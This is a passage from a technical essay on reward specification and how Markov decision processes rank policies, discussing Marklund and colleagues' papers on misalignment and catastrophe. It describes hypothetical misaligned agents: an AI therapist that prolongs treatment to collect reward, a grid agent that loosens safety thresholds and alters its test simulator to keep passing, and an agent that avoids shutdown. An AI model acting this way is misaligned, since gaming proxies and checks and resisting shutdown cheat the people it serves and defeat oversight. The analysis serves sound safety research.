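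Marklund and colleagues' example of an AI therapist fits this version better. The therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who have to practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the proxy rewards each short period of restraint, and a cured patient leaves and so stops generating reward, the therapist can collect more reward by repeating the short exercises and never curing anyone. The example is hypothetical, and they expect that a provider who noticed this behaviour would fix it, though other intermediate goals might then cause similar trouble.

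### An objective over whole outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, partly answers Thorstad's request for an argument that safe rewards are hard to specify. In their argument, an outcome is a whole course of events, such as all the prompts, data and test logs that a coding agent will ever receive. The true reward r\* assigns a number to each outcome, without using state frequencies or long-run averages, and the designer wants to maximise the expected value of r\*. The agent knows exactly how its policies affect outcomes, and it maximises the expected value of a proxy r̂ that the designer fixed in advance.

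They illustrate the concern with an agent that has to reduce power outages. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. To keep passing its tests, it also modifies the simulator that runs them. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

They define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is what the designer can expect from a policy chosen without detailed knowledge of the environment. The primordial value is what the designer can expect when a fully informed agent pursues an objective that contains no information about r\*. In the cases that concern them, the primordial value is much lower. They put a safety threshold V<sup>†</sup> between the two and count expected performance below it as catastrophic.

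Their main theorem gives the least information a proxy must contain to keep performance at or above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, or roughly how many bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. On the right, p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the corresponding standard deviation. The last factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, which measures how different their probabilities of heads are.

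Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits. If no particular outcome has more than a one in a million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. This number is large mainly because p is small, since lowering V̄ + σ̄/2 to 0.000001 raises the divergence only to about 9 bits.

A simplified version shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to point to a good outcome in almost every group. If the reward of one outcome tells us nothing about the reward of another, information about one group is useless for the rest. The designer therefore has to supply about 2.3 bits for each of the million groups.

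The theorem assumes this lack of connection. Before the designer specifies anything, the rewards of different outcomes must be independent and identically distributed, and independent of which outcomes are attainable. For a coding agent, the three researchers suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure looks like an overestimate, because the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long one takes to write out. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to find one.

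Independence is the bigger problem, because people's wishes usually cover many outcomes at once. The paper addresses this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes so that rewards are equal within each group, and p becomes the probability that the agent can reach a given group. The paper argues that p can stay tiny, because similar outcomes may be either all attainable or all unattainable.

That is hard to believe for broad groups. There are countless ways for the lights to stay on all winter, and a competent agent could probably bring about one of them even though it couldn't bring about most. If the agent can reach such a group half the time, the bound in our example falls from 2.3 million bits to less than five. The theorem doesn't establish whether people's wishes divide outcomes into a few broad groups or a vast number of narrow ones.

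The bound is also easier to meet with some sources of data than others. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so a million choices alone couldn't supply 2.3 million bits. But a language model has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which presumably contains far more information about what people want.

A proxy that contains too little information to be safe with an agent that is very good at pursuing it can still be useful with a more restrained agent. A third theorem considers an agent held close to the policies that a designer would choose without detailed knowledge of the environment. As long as those policies aren't all equally good, some proxy and some degree of restraint let this agent do better than the contemporary value, however few bits are available.

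### Measuring catastrophe from what people already have

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) look for a better way to measure how bad an outcome is. They say an early version of their other paper defined catastrophe by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now call this definition problematic because it depends on what such an agent is likely to do.

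Their new definition compares performance with what happens if nobody deploys the agent. They call this the baseline value, V<sub>∅</sub>, and anything below it is harmful. To measure how harmful, they use the orthogonal value, V<sub>⊥</sub>, which is the value of a random sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Many such sequences are possible, so they choose the one whose probability distribution has the shortest computer program. Performance V is then η-catastrophic if

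$$V \le \eta V_\perp + (1-\eta)V_\emptyset$$

for a number η between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the designer has lost the whole difference between the two values.

In the numerical example, the world's state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid that wraps around at the edges. The designer wants to reach one location and avoid another, and people gradually move the state towards the good one. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the improvement people are expected to make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a sequence unrelated to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the bad location as the good one. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

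Marklund and colleagues give a less abstract example using the building game Minecraft. A player spends a long time building a city and then considers deploying an AI helper. One very short program fills every block of the world at random, and another leaves the world empty, so neither world contains the city. They argue that no program this short could describe a city anyone would want, so the orthogonal value corresponds to losing everything the player has built. A short program is also very unlikely to produce a city the player would detest, such as one full of giant spiders for someone with a phobia of them, so the worst possible value is far lower than the orthogonal value.

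This is a big change from the three-state example, where severe misalignment meant the minimum possible average. A malicious agent would aim for that minimum, while most concern about misaligned AI involves agents that cause harm while pursuing something else. A baseline also separates harmful behaviour from behaviour that is merely less useful than it could be.

But the new definition is hard to apply to the three-state example. Suppose that without an agent the process stays in the common state, so the baseline is 0 per step. If the simplest distribution is a random choice among the three states at each step, its average reward is (0 − 1 + 20)/3, or about 6.3 per step. That is more than five times what the best policy can earn, because choosing states at random doesn't account for how hard it is to reach the terminal goal. Marklund and colleagues say the definition is meaningful only when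 the baseline exceeds the orthogonal value, and here it doesn't.

### If people don't rank policies by long-run averages

Turner and colleagues' result holds whatever we assume about human preferences, because it doesn't involve them. Those preferences matter only in judging whether an agent that avoids shutdown has done anything wrong. The three-state result also holds for a person who discounts future reward, as long as the agent is patient enough.

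Marklund and colleagues' shutdown argument works better if the human does not rank policies by long-run average reward. Suppose she gets a reward of M once, when the agent shuts down, and nothing before or after. If shutdown still lies ahead, the working state has a relative value of M, so any amount of conflation gives it a positive proxy reward. Being off has a proxy reward of 0, so an agent that maximises the long-run average of the proxy reward never shuts down. If the human discounts future reward, she loses the discounted value of M, which is close to M if she is patient and shutdown would have been quick. But if she ranks policies by the long-run average of her true reward, staying on and shutting down are equally good, because both average 0.

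The information theorem assumes the designer maximises an expected reward over outcomes, but that reward needn't be an average. The theorem therefore covers many people who reject the long-run average, though not someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their outcome. If the designer ranked policies by a long-run average in a small MDP, the theorem's independence assumption would fail. In the three-state example, her whole ranking depends on three numbers, which a proxy could encode in a few dozen bits. The information requirement is large when preferences are much less regular than that, or when an enormous number of states have unrelated rewards.

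*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* already assumes that the designer discounts, so it doesn't need the long-run average either, and switching to the average would make its definition miss some disasters. In the grid example, the long-run baseline would be about 0.96 per step and the orthogonal value would still be 0, so the formula would work. But if an agent moved the state to a random position once and was then removed, people would need at most about 60 steps, on average, to bring it back to the good location, and the long-run average would be the same as if nothing had happened. A designer who discounts by 0.9 would lose much of her discounted value of 7.8. Similarly, destroying the Minecraft city would do no harm by the long-run average if the player could always rebuild it, however many years that took.

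## A reward received once: policies the long-run average cannot tell apart

A gain or loss confined to finitely many steps, like the destruction of the Minecraft city, does not change the long-run average. If two policies earn the same rewards from step 1,000 onwards, they have the same average, whatever happened before that. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, calls this the standard criticism of the average reward criterion and gives a small example that shows its extent.

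### Jonsson's two streams

The decision-maker chooses once, at the start, between two options. The first pays 2 and the second pays c. After that, the process alternates between two states for ever, and nothing anyone does makes a difference. Moving one way pays 0 and moving back pays 2. The options lead to opposite ends of this cycle, so they produce these rewards:

- First option: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...
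- Second option: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...

The second stream is the first delayed by one step, with a reward of c in the first step. Both have a long-run average of 1, whatever c is. If c is a million, the second stream's running average is still about 2 after a million steps, but it falls to about 1.001 after a billion and has a limit of 1. Someone who ranks policies by the long-run average is therefore indifferent between starting with a million and starting with 2, and would still be indifferent if c were minus a million.

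An agent that maximises the long-run average is also indifferent to a reward received once, even when its reward function is exactly right. It has no reason to take the million, so whether it does depends on how its algorithm breaks ties.

### When curing a patient counts

Many things people want are achievements, which happen once. The AI therapist in the previous section was supposed to cure its patients, but it might instead repeat short exercises for ever. Marklund and colleagues imagine that its proxy comes from choices between transcripts of professional therapy, but they don't write down a true reward, which would determine whether the long-run average favours curing anyone.

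Suppose treatment takes 20 weeks, and the true reward is 60 in the week a patient recovers and 0 in every other week. A therapist who permanently cures the patient earns 60 once, so the long-run average is 0. A therapist who keeps the patient in treatment for life without curing them also averages 0, so long-run average reward rates the two policies equally.

If patients can relapse and start treatment again, the ranking gets worse. The table compares this reward with one that gives 1 for every healthy week.

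| Result of the therapy | Average with 60 per recovery | Average with 1 per healthy week |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery, then relapse after 10 weeks on average | 2 | 0.33 |
| Recovery, then relapse after 100 weeks on average | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Permanent recovery | 0 | 1 |

When the reward is for recovering, the long-run average measures how often patients recover, so the therapist whose patients repeatedly relapse and recover scores highest. For a lasting cure to score higher, the true reward must be given at every step the patient is healthy.

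This makes the therapist a poor fit for the mechanism in the three-state example, where the agent couldn't visit the high-reward state often (property P1). A permanently cured patient stays in the high-reward state, so P1 fails. Being healthy also has the highest relative value, so blending reward with relative value still ranks it highest, just as it ranked "off" highest in the shutdown table.

A steady flow of new patients would restore P1. A therapist that cures people would then earn 60 every 20 weeks, or 3 per week, while one that doesn't would earn nothing. But as long as there is always someone to treat, the therapist earns 3 per week whether or not the cures last.

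Even the reward for healthy weeks relies on an idealisation, since real patients die. If the model includes death as an absorbing state with a reward of 0, every policy for a single patient averages 0 again, and thirty extra years of health make no difference to the average. To use the average, we have to leave death out or model an endless succession of patients.

Games that end have the same problem. If completing the level in Montezuma's Revenge ends the game, as Marklund and colleagues say, then completing it and standing on the ladder forever both have a true average of 0, so standing on the ladder isn't a failure by their own measure. Completing the level can raise the average only if the game restarts, as it effectively did in the Atari experiments.

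Restarts also change how the long-run average ranks policies. Suppose a quick route through a level earns 100 points in 500 steps, and a thorough one earns 150 in 1,000. With endless restarts, the quick route averages 0.2 points per step and the thorough one 0.15. Someone who will play only once and wants the highest score should take the thorough route.

### Finer ways to compare policies

Several ways of comparing policies without discounting do take early rewards into account. The most intuitive is overtaking, which compares running totals of expected reward. One policy is at least as good as another if any shortfall in its total eventually becomes and stays negligible.

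In Jonsson's example, the first stream leads the second by 2 − c after an odd number of steps and by −c after an even number. The first stream is better if c is 0 or less, because it is never behind, and the second is better if c is 2 or more. When c is between 0 and 2, the lead alternates between them at every step forever, so the overtaking criterion does not rank either above the other. No policy is then overtaking-optimal, even though there is only one choice to make. Jonsson notes that this can also happen in MDPs with random transitions.

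In 1966, Arthur Veinott proposed averaging the leads themselves, a method researchers now call average overtaking. In the example, the leads alternate between 2 − c and −c. Their average is 1 − c, so the first stream is at least as good exactly when c is at most 1.

Comparing the streams by relative value gives the same answer. We can take the difference between their discounted totals and let the discount factor approach one:

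$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^2}-\left(c+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}-c\;\longrightarrow\;1-c$$

This test goes back to Blackwell, who in 1962 called policies that pass it nearly optimal. Later writers call them bias-optimal, 0-discount optimal or 1-optimal.

Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, confirmed Veinott's conjecture that his criterion always has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning its choices don't depend on the date. Jonsson's example is a variation on one of theirs. In finite MDPs, the average overtaking and relative value criteria always have the same optimal policies. Flynn shows that the optimal policies can differ when there are infinitely many states, even countably many. A policy that is optimal by either criterion may then not have the highest long-run average.

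Blackwell optimality (being best for every discount factor γ close enough to one) is slightly stricter. When c is 1, the two streams have equal relative value. But the first stream's discounted total is larger by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below one, so only the first is Blackwell-optimal.

| Value of c | Long-run average | Overtaking | Average overtaking and relative value | Blackwell optimality |
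|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | Tie | First | First | First |
| Between 0 and 1 | Tie | No verdict | First | First |
| 1 | Tie | No verdict | Tie | First |
| Between 1 and 2 | Tie | No verdict | Second | Second |
| 2 or more | Tie | Second | Second | Second |

In 1969 Veinott arranged these criteria in a single family. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* defines a policy as n-discount optimal if its lead in discounted total over any other policy, divided by (1 − γ)<sup>n</sup>, does not have a negative limit as γ approaches one. Setting n = −1 gives the long-run average criterion, and n = 0 gives relative value. In Jonsson's example with c = 1, setting n = 1 breaks the tie, because the first stream's lead divided by 1 − γ has a limit of 1/2. Veinott showed that setting n to the number of states always gives Blackwell optimality.

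Criteria higher up this family can separate policies that lower ones rank equally. If recovery earns 60 once, curing the patient has a relative value of 60 and not curing them has a relative value of 0. But a cure after 2,000 weeks has the same relative value as a cure after 20 weeks, because an undiscounted total doesn't depend on when the reward arrives. Blackwell optimality ranks the earlier cure higher.

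A similar issue comes up when developers train language models to reason. If the model is rewarded once, at the end, for a correct answer, the undiscounted total is the same however long the reasoning was. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the reward for correctness as the reasoning gets longer. It shows that Blackwell-optimal policies have the highest undiscounted success rate and, among policies with that rate, favour shorter reasoning. The long-run average does not capture differences in either success rate or reasoning length here.

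### Jonsson's axioms

Jonsson wanted to know which of these criteria someone has to use if she doesn't discount but does care about finite periods. He states eight axioms about preferences between streams of expected rewards. The long-run average satisfies all but the first.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does the average satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A stream that is never lower than another, and higher at some step, is strictly better | No |
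| A2 | Swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference | Yes |
| A3 | If one stream is strictly better than another whenever we replace all rewards after step n with zeros, for every large n, it is at least as good in full | Yes |
| A4 | Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking | Yes |
| A5 | Adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking | Yes |
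| A6 | Any two streams produced by stationary policies can be compared | Yes |
| A7 | A stream that is at least as good as each of a converging series of streams is at least as good as their limit | Yes |
| A8 | Delaying a stream by one step, and receiving its long-run average in the meantime, is neither a gain nor a loss | Yes |

The average satisfies some of these conditions only trivially. It satisfies A3 only because every stream that ends in zeros averages 0, so it never ranks one such stream strictly above another. It satisfies A8 because, under the average, any reward at all counts as fair compensation for a one-step delay.

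A1 is hard to give up, because it requires only that adding a reward without reducing any other be an improvement. It differs from the monotonicity condition in Marinacci's defence of averaging, which concerned improvements in every period, and it contradicts the main axiom of that defence, time invariance. Deleting the first reward from 1, 0, 0, 0, ... leaves 0, 0, 0, ..., so time invariance requires indifference between these streams, while A1 requires a strict preference for the first.

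Jonsson points out, though, that the known axiomatic defences of the average assume that preferences have a numerical representation and don't depend on the order of rewards. Without discounting, these assumptions are incompatible with A1. So if someone cares about every period and treats them all alike, their preferences can't be represented numerically.

His first theorem shows that if preferences satisfy A1 to A5, any stationary policy they rank best among stationary policies is also best by average overtaking. Such preferences may not rank any policy best, however, since overtaking satisfies all five axioms and can still leave policies unranked. If preferences also satisfy A6 and A7, they rank stationary policies exactly as average overtaking does, and therefore as the average and relative value do in combination.

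Another theorem gets the same ranking from just A1, A5 and A8. The argument is easiest to follow for two streams u and v with the same average. Let σ be the sequence of u's running leads over v, which in the example is 2 − c, −c, 2 − c and so on. Each lead minus the one before it is the difference between u and v at that step, so

$$u-v=\sigma-(0,\sigma)$$

where (0, σ) is σ delayed by one step with a 0 in front. By A5, comparing u with v is therefore the same as comparing σ with (0, σ). By A8, a fair payment for delaying σ would be its average. If that average is positive, a payment of 0 is too little, and A1 makes σ better than (0, σ). So u is better than v when its average lead is positive, which is what average overtaking says. In Jonsson's example, A8 sets the fair payment for delaying the first stream at 1, and c is the actual payment.

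If we accept undiscounted rewards, these theorems are good support for using relative value to break ties. They don't show that people satisfy the axioms. They apply to stationary policies in finite MDPs, and Jonsson could not determine whether his first theorem holds when policies may depend on the date.

### Are ties rare or harmless?

Marklund and Van Roy used this tie-breaker in 2024, but the 2026 misalignment paper uses the average alone. One defence of this simpler definition is that exact ties are too rare to matter.

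That is true of policies with different expected state frequencies. They tie only if their differences in frequency, weighted by reward, sum to zero, and almost any small change in the rewards would break the tie. But policies with the same frequencies tie whatever the rewards are, and this is common. Suppose a process passes through ten start-up states that it never revisits, with two actions available in each, and always ends in the same permanent regime. For any fixed behaviour after start-up, 1,024 policies have the same average. Jonsson's example works like this, which is why changing c never breaks the tie. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes a smaller case from Martin Puterman's textbook, with two states, where every stationary policy averages −1 and the policies differ only in the rewards earned before the process settles.

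A better defence is that policies with the same long-run average often differ too little in total reward to matter. In the taxi problem, the driver's starting town was worth at most about one trip's takings under the best policy. We can judge other cases by comparing the one-time amount at stake with what the process earns over the period the person cares about. If a badly planned start-up wastes a year's income from a machine that runs for thirty years, ignoring the loss is an error of about 3%. But if the only reward is a single recovery, the long-run average leaves out all of the reward.

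Start-up behaviour matters in control engineering too. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls policies that maximise only the average "arguably not highly suitable in practice", because the average does not depend on a system's transient behaviour. It recommends using relative value to fix this, and notes that under mild conditions only one policy is then optimal.

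The lack of a tie-breaker doesn't affect the main misalignment results. In the three-state example, the best policy averages 19/17 and the misaligned one averages −1, so they don't tie. It does matter in the version of the shutdown example with a single reward of M, where breaking the tie by relative value would make the agent's failure to shut down a loss of M.

Tie-breaking is harder to implement in an agent than to define. When the MDP is known, *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* splits the calculation into three ordinary MDPs, each of which policy iteration or linear programming can solve. But an agent that learns from experience has only estimates of the averages. If two options tie, estimation error will almost always make one look slightly better, so a rule that breaks only exact ties will almost never apply. The agent could pass up a reward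 of a million at the start because it overestimated the other option's average by 0.001.

One way around this is to treat near-ties as ties. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* proposes a method that first identifies actions that approximately preserve the best average. It then solves a second average-reward problem restricted to those actions, using the negative of the estimated relative value as the reward. According to the paper, which only outlines the method, the result should be close to bias-optimal when the approximations are accurate enough. The method also requires a tolerance for what counts as a near-tie, and the agent will then accept a slightly lower average in exchange for a large one-time gain. This is a sensible compromise, but it means the average no longer has strict priority.

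### A finite loss against a tiny permanent gain

That strict priority is the more serious problem. Suppose the owner of the repairable machine can pay a one-time cost of a million for an overhaul that reduces the probability of a breakdown from 0.1 per step to 0.09999. With fast repair, the overhaul raises the machine's long-run average from 0.833333 to 0.833347, so by this criterion the owner should pay.

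The gain is about 0.000014 per step, so the overhaul takes 72 billion steps to make up for the reward it loses. If each step is a day, that is nearly 200 million years. Relative value does not affect the ranking, because it only breaks ties between equal averages and these averages differ. Overtaking also favours the overhaul, because its total reward eventually becomes higher and stays higher. So does Blackwell optimality, because a discount factor close enough to one gives the later gains enough weight to exceed the loss.

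Jonsson's axioms lead to the same answer. Suppose policy A's average reward is higher than policy B's by g. Reducing A's rewards by g at every step after some date makes the two averages equal. If the date is late enough, A will have built up such a large lead by then that even its reduced stream is better than B's. By A1, its actual stream is better still. This holds however much A loses at the beginning, so anyone who accepts A1, A5 and A8 must prefer the policy with the higher average.

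The owner has to reject one of the axioms to refuse the overhaul. An owner who discounts future rewards rejects A2 and A8, since she cares when a reward arrives. A defender of the long-run average can answer that refusing is a mistake if the machine will run forever and every day matters equally. I think that answer is right under those assumptions, but it requires extraordinary confidence that the machine will run forever.

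Even a tiny chance that the process will end is enough to reverse the decision. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* points out that if a process has the same probability of ending at each step, its expected total reward equals a discounted total, with the probability of surviving each step as the discount factor. If the factory has a one in ten million chance of closing on any day, it will last about 27,000 years on average. Over that time, the overhaul earns back about 139 of the million it cost.

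## A coin flip that fixes the future: risk and irreversible choices

The chance that the factory closes matters because closure would shorten the process. Chance also matters when a process is certain to run forever, and there too the long-run average can hide differences people care about.

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two electricity supplies. With the first, the power is on every other day forever. With the second, one toss of a fair coin decides whether the power is on every day or never.

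We can treat these as two policies in the same MDP. A fair coin sends the process to the state "on" or the state "off". One policy then switches state every day, so the coin only decides which kind of day comes first. The other stays where the coin put it. Both have expected state frequencies of one half each, so both have a long-run average reward of

$$\tfrac12\, r(\text{on}) + \tfrac12\, r(\text{off})$$

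whatever numbers r assigns to the two states. A clinic with a battery that lasts a day would much rather have power every other day. A clinic that stores vaccines and has no battery would prefer the coin toss, because alternate-day power would spoil every batch. No reward on these two states can represent either preference.

### Averaging over time and over chance

The expected frequency of a state s is

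$$d_\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(S_t=s)$$

The probability on the right averages over possible futures, and the sum averages over time. Both operations are linear, so having power on half the days in every future counts the same as having power every day in half the futures.

The finer criteria from the previous section don't distinguish the two policies either. After the toss, the probability of having power on any given day is one half under both, so their expected rewards are equal at every step and they tie under discounting, relative value and Blackwell optimality. The policies differ only in how one day's state is related to the next, which expected rewards on these states do not capture.

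A reward on actions could distinguish the two policies, for instance by giving a small bonus for each switch. But a third policy that switches with probability 0.001 per day would receive only a thousandth of the bonus that daily alternation does, even though both keep the power on half the time in the long run in every future. The bonus measures how often the power goes on or off, which is a poor guide to whether the clinic risks losing it for good.

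### The distribution of averages

Here, m is the average reward that a single run ends up earning. If "on" earns 1 and "off" earns 0, m is always 1/2 under alternation, while under the coin toss it is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The long-run average is the expectation of m, so it is 1/2 in both cases.

The same distinction arises for other functions of the state frequencies. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, compare applying a function to the expected frequencies with applying it to the frequencies in actual runs and then taking the expectation. The two results always agree for a linear function such as average reward. For other functions they can differ, a point that Santos and colleagues trace to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman.

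One of their examples is a choice between two absorbing states, scored by the sum of the squared frequencies. A fair coin toss gives expected frequencies of 1/2 and 1/2, which score 1/2. But every run spends all its time in one state and scores 1. If we pool the frequencies of K independent runs, the expected score is 1/2 + 1/(2K), or 0.55 for ten runs. A health ministry with thousands of clinics, each tossing its own coin, could therefore be nearly certain that about half of them will have power, but a single clinic has only one run.

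This problem doesn't arise when a policy's Markov chain has only one recurrent class, because the realised average then equals the expected average with probability one (*Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives*, 2015). This is true of the taxi driver, the repairable machine, and the two main policies in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where an agent that stays at the instrumental goal is certain to average −1. Their result therefore doesn't depend on how the human feels about long-run risk.

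### What rewards can express about risk

A defender of the average can reply that rewards can encode attitudes to risk. Suppose the clinic could also have a permanent half-strength supply, which we model as a third absorbing state. A cautious clinic could assign a reward of 1 to "on", 0 to "off" and 0.7 to "half strength". It would then prefer half strength to the coin toss, by 0.7 to 0.5. Each absorbing state stands for one whole future, so its reward can be the utility of that future, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee that suitable utilities exist.

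The reply fails for alternation because alternation has no state of its own. Its average reward depends only on the rewards for "on" and "off", so it still ties with the coin toss.

A clinic that prefers alternation can still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, by giving the alternating history a utility of 0.7. Its preference conflicts instead with the axiom about time that Bowling and colleagues add. Write u(on, off) for the utility of a day with power followed by a day without. In its undiscounted form, the axiom implies that putting the same day in front of two histories leaves the gap between their utilities unchanged. Therefore

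$$u(\text{on},\text{on})-u(\text{on},\text{off}) \;=\; u(\text{on})-u(\text{off}) \;=\; u(\text{off},\text{on})-u(\text{off},\text{off})$$

Rearranging gives u(on, on) + u(off, off) = u(on, off) + u(off, on), so a coin toss between two good days and two bad days must be exactly as good as a toss between a good day followed by a bad one and a bad day followed by a good one. The same is true with any fixed discount factor.

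Adding detail to the state often solves the problem. If the clinic really wants usable vaccines, the state can record their condition and the battery's charge. With a one-day battery, alternation keeps the vaccines usable all the time, while the coin toss does so with a probability of only one half. Many reasons for preferring one supply to the other are practical like this, and ordinary rewards on a more detailed state can represent them.

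But someone might still prefer a mixed future to a gamble between a wholly good one and a wholly bad one, even after the model includes every practical consequence. To represent her preference, the state has to record which kind of future she has entered. Recording yesterday's state isn't enough, because a policy that switches once in a thousand days would look almost the same as one that never switches. The label also depends on what the agent will do later, since "on" is permanent only if the policy never switches. A reward based on such labels spreads the utility of a whole future over its days. It no longer measures how good a particular day is, as the first of the three claims behind the long-run average says it should.

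### Penalising variance

We could instead keep the simple reward and change the criterion. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee proposed subtracting a penalty for variability in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, published in 1989. For chains in which every state keeps recurring, *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states their measure of variability as a sum over state frequencies. With rewards on states, the penalised score is

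$$\bar r_\pi-\lambda\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\big(r(s)-\bar r_\pi\big)^2$$

where λ is the weight of the penalty.

This formula depends only on the expected frequencies and the rewards, so if we apply it to our two policies, it can't separate them either. Both score 1/2 − λ/4. To separate them, we have to choose more carefully which deviations to penalise. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013), in *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, define three kinds of variance:

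$$\begin{aligned}
\text{global}&=\mathbb E\big[(m-\bar r_\pi)^2\big]\\
\text{local}&=\mathbb E\Big[\lim_{T\to\infty}\tfrac1T\textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(r(S_t)-m)^2\Big]\\
\text{hybrid}&=\mathbb E\Big[\lim_{T\to\infty}\tfrac1T\textstyle\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(r(S_t)-\bar r_\pi)^2\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Global variance measures how far each run's average reward differs from the expected average. Local variance measures how much the reward fluctuates within a run. For both of our policies, hybrid variance is the sum of the other two and equals the variance in the penalty above.

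| Policy | Global variance | Local variance | Hybrid variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Coin toss | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Penalising global variance favours alternation, which suits the clinic with a battery, while penalising local variance favours the coin toss, which suits the clinic with vaccines. Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a video stream that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. The user is certain to average 2 megabits per second, so the global variance is 0, but the local variance is 8 and the video may stutter badly. *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* also defines two measures of variability for long-run averages and notes that they differ in general.

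These criteria have some strange consequences. If the clinic penalises global variance with a weight of 3, the coin toss scores 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, while the certainty of never having power scores 0. The clinic would refuse a coin toss that could give it power for ever and could not leave it worse off.

This violates the independence axiom. The clinic prefers "on" to "off", so it should prefer an even chance of "on" or "off" to "off" for certain. Bowling and colleagues discuss a different example with a variance penalty, attribute the problem to their axiom about time, and solve it by enlarging the state. Enlarging the state can recover the best policy in their example, but it doesn't make a variance penalty compatible with independence in general.

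Variance penalties also make people go back on their plans. In an example adapted from Brázdil and colleagues, an owner has a one-half chance of getting a machine that costs her 4 per step forever. Otherwise she gets one that costs 5 per step, which she can swap for one that costs nothing. She wants the lowest average cost with a global variance of at most 2.

If she always swaps, her expected cost is 2, but the variance is 4, which is too high. If she never swaps, her expected cost is 4.5. The best plan is to swap with probability 1/5 when she first gets the expensive machine, and otherwise keep it forever. This gives an expected cost of 4 and a variance of exactly 2.

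The plan requires memory, so the policies we have used so far, which depend only on the current state, can't carry it out. If she swapped with probability 1/5 at every step, she would be certain to swap eventually. The plan also makes no sense to her once she has the expensive machine, because swapping would now cost nothing per step, with no variance. She would be keeping the expensive machine only to make its cost similar to that of a machine she didn't get.

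*Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) explains that this kind of inconsistency arises because variances, unlike rewards, don't add up over time. *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games* (2025) makes the same point about the long-run variance in the 1989 penalty. The penalty for each step depends on the policy's average reward, which depends on what the policy does everywhere else, so standard dynamic programming does not apply.

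The calculations are harder too. Finding the highest expected average takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Brázdil and colleagues show that deciding whether some policy meets given limits on the mean and on local or hybrid variance is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. For global variance, they show only that the problem is in PSPACE, which allows polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. These are upper bounds, so faster methods may exist. If the variance must be exactly zero, polynomial time is enough for all three kinds. For processes with a fixed end, *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that some versions of the problem are strongly NP-complete, which makes an efficient exact method unlikely.

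### A utility for the realised average

A simpler criterion is a general form of the square-root rule from the discussion of clip comparisons. It applies a utility function u to each run's average:

$$U(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[u(m)]$$

If u is the square root, alternation scores about 0.71 and the coin toss scores 0.5. If u curves upwards, as the square does, the coin toss scores higher. If u is increasing, adding a chance of something better, with no added risk of something worse, never lowers a policy's score. The criterion also satisfies independence, because it is an expected utility over whole futures.

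It also keeps the owner from regretting her plan. The realised average doesn't depend on any finite number of early rewards, so when she reaches a new state, she compares her remaining options just as she did when she planned for it.

If u is increasing, finding the best policy isn't much harder than before. Every run eventually settles in some group of states that the agent can keep moving around in for ever. Within each group, the agent does best by earning the highest possible average, whatever the shape of u. We can therefore find that average for each group, replace every reward in the group with the utility of that average, and solve an ordinary average-reward problem to decide which groups to aim for. This finds the best policy, but to rank the others we still need the distribution of each one's realised average.

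The main drawback is that the criterion keeps most of the average's other weaknesses. It ignores one-time gains and losses, and it scores alternate-day power the same as a steady supply with a reward of 1/2. It can also fail to account for risks that are effectively permanent.

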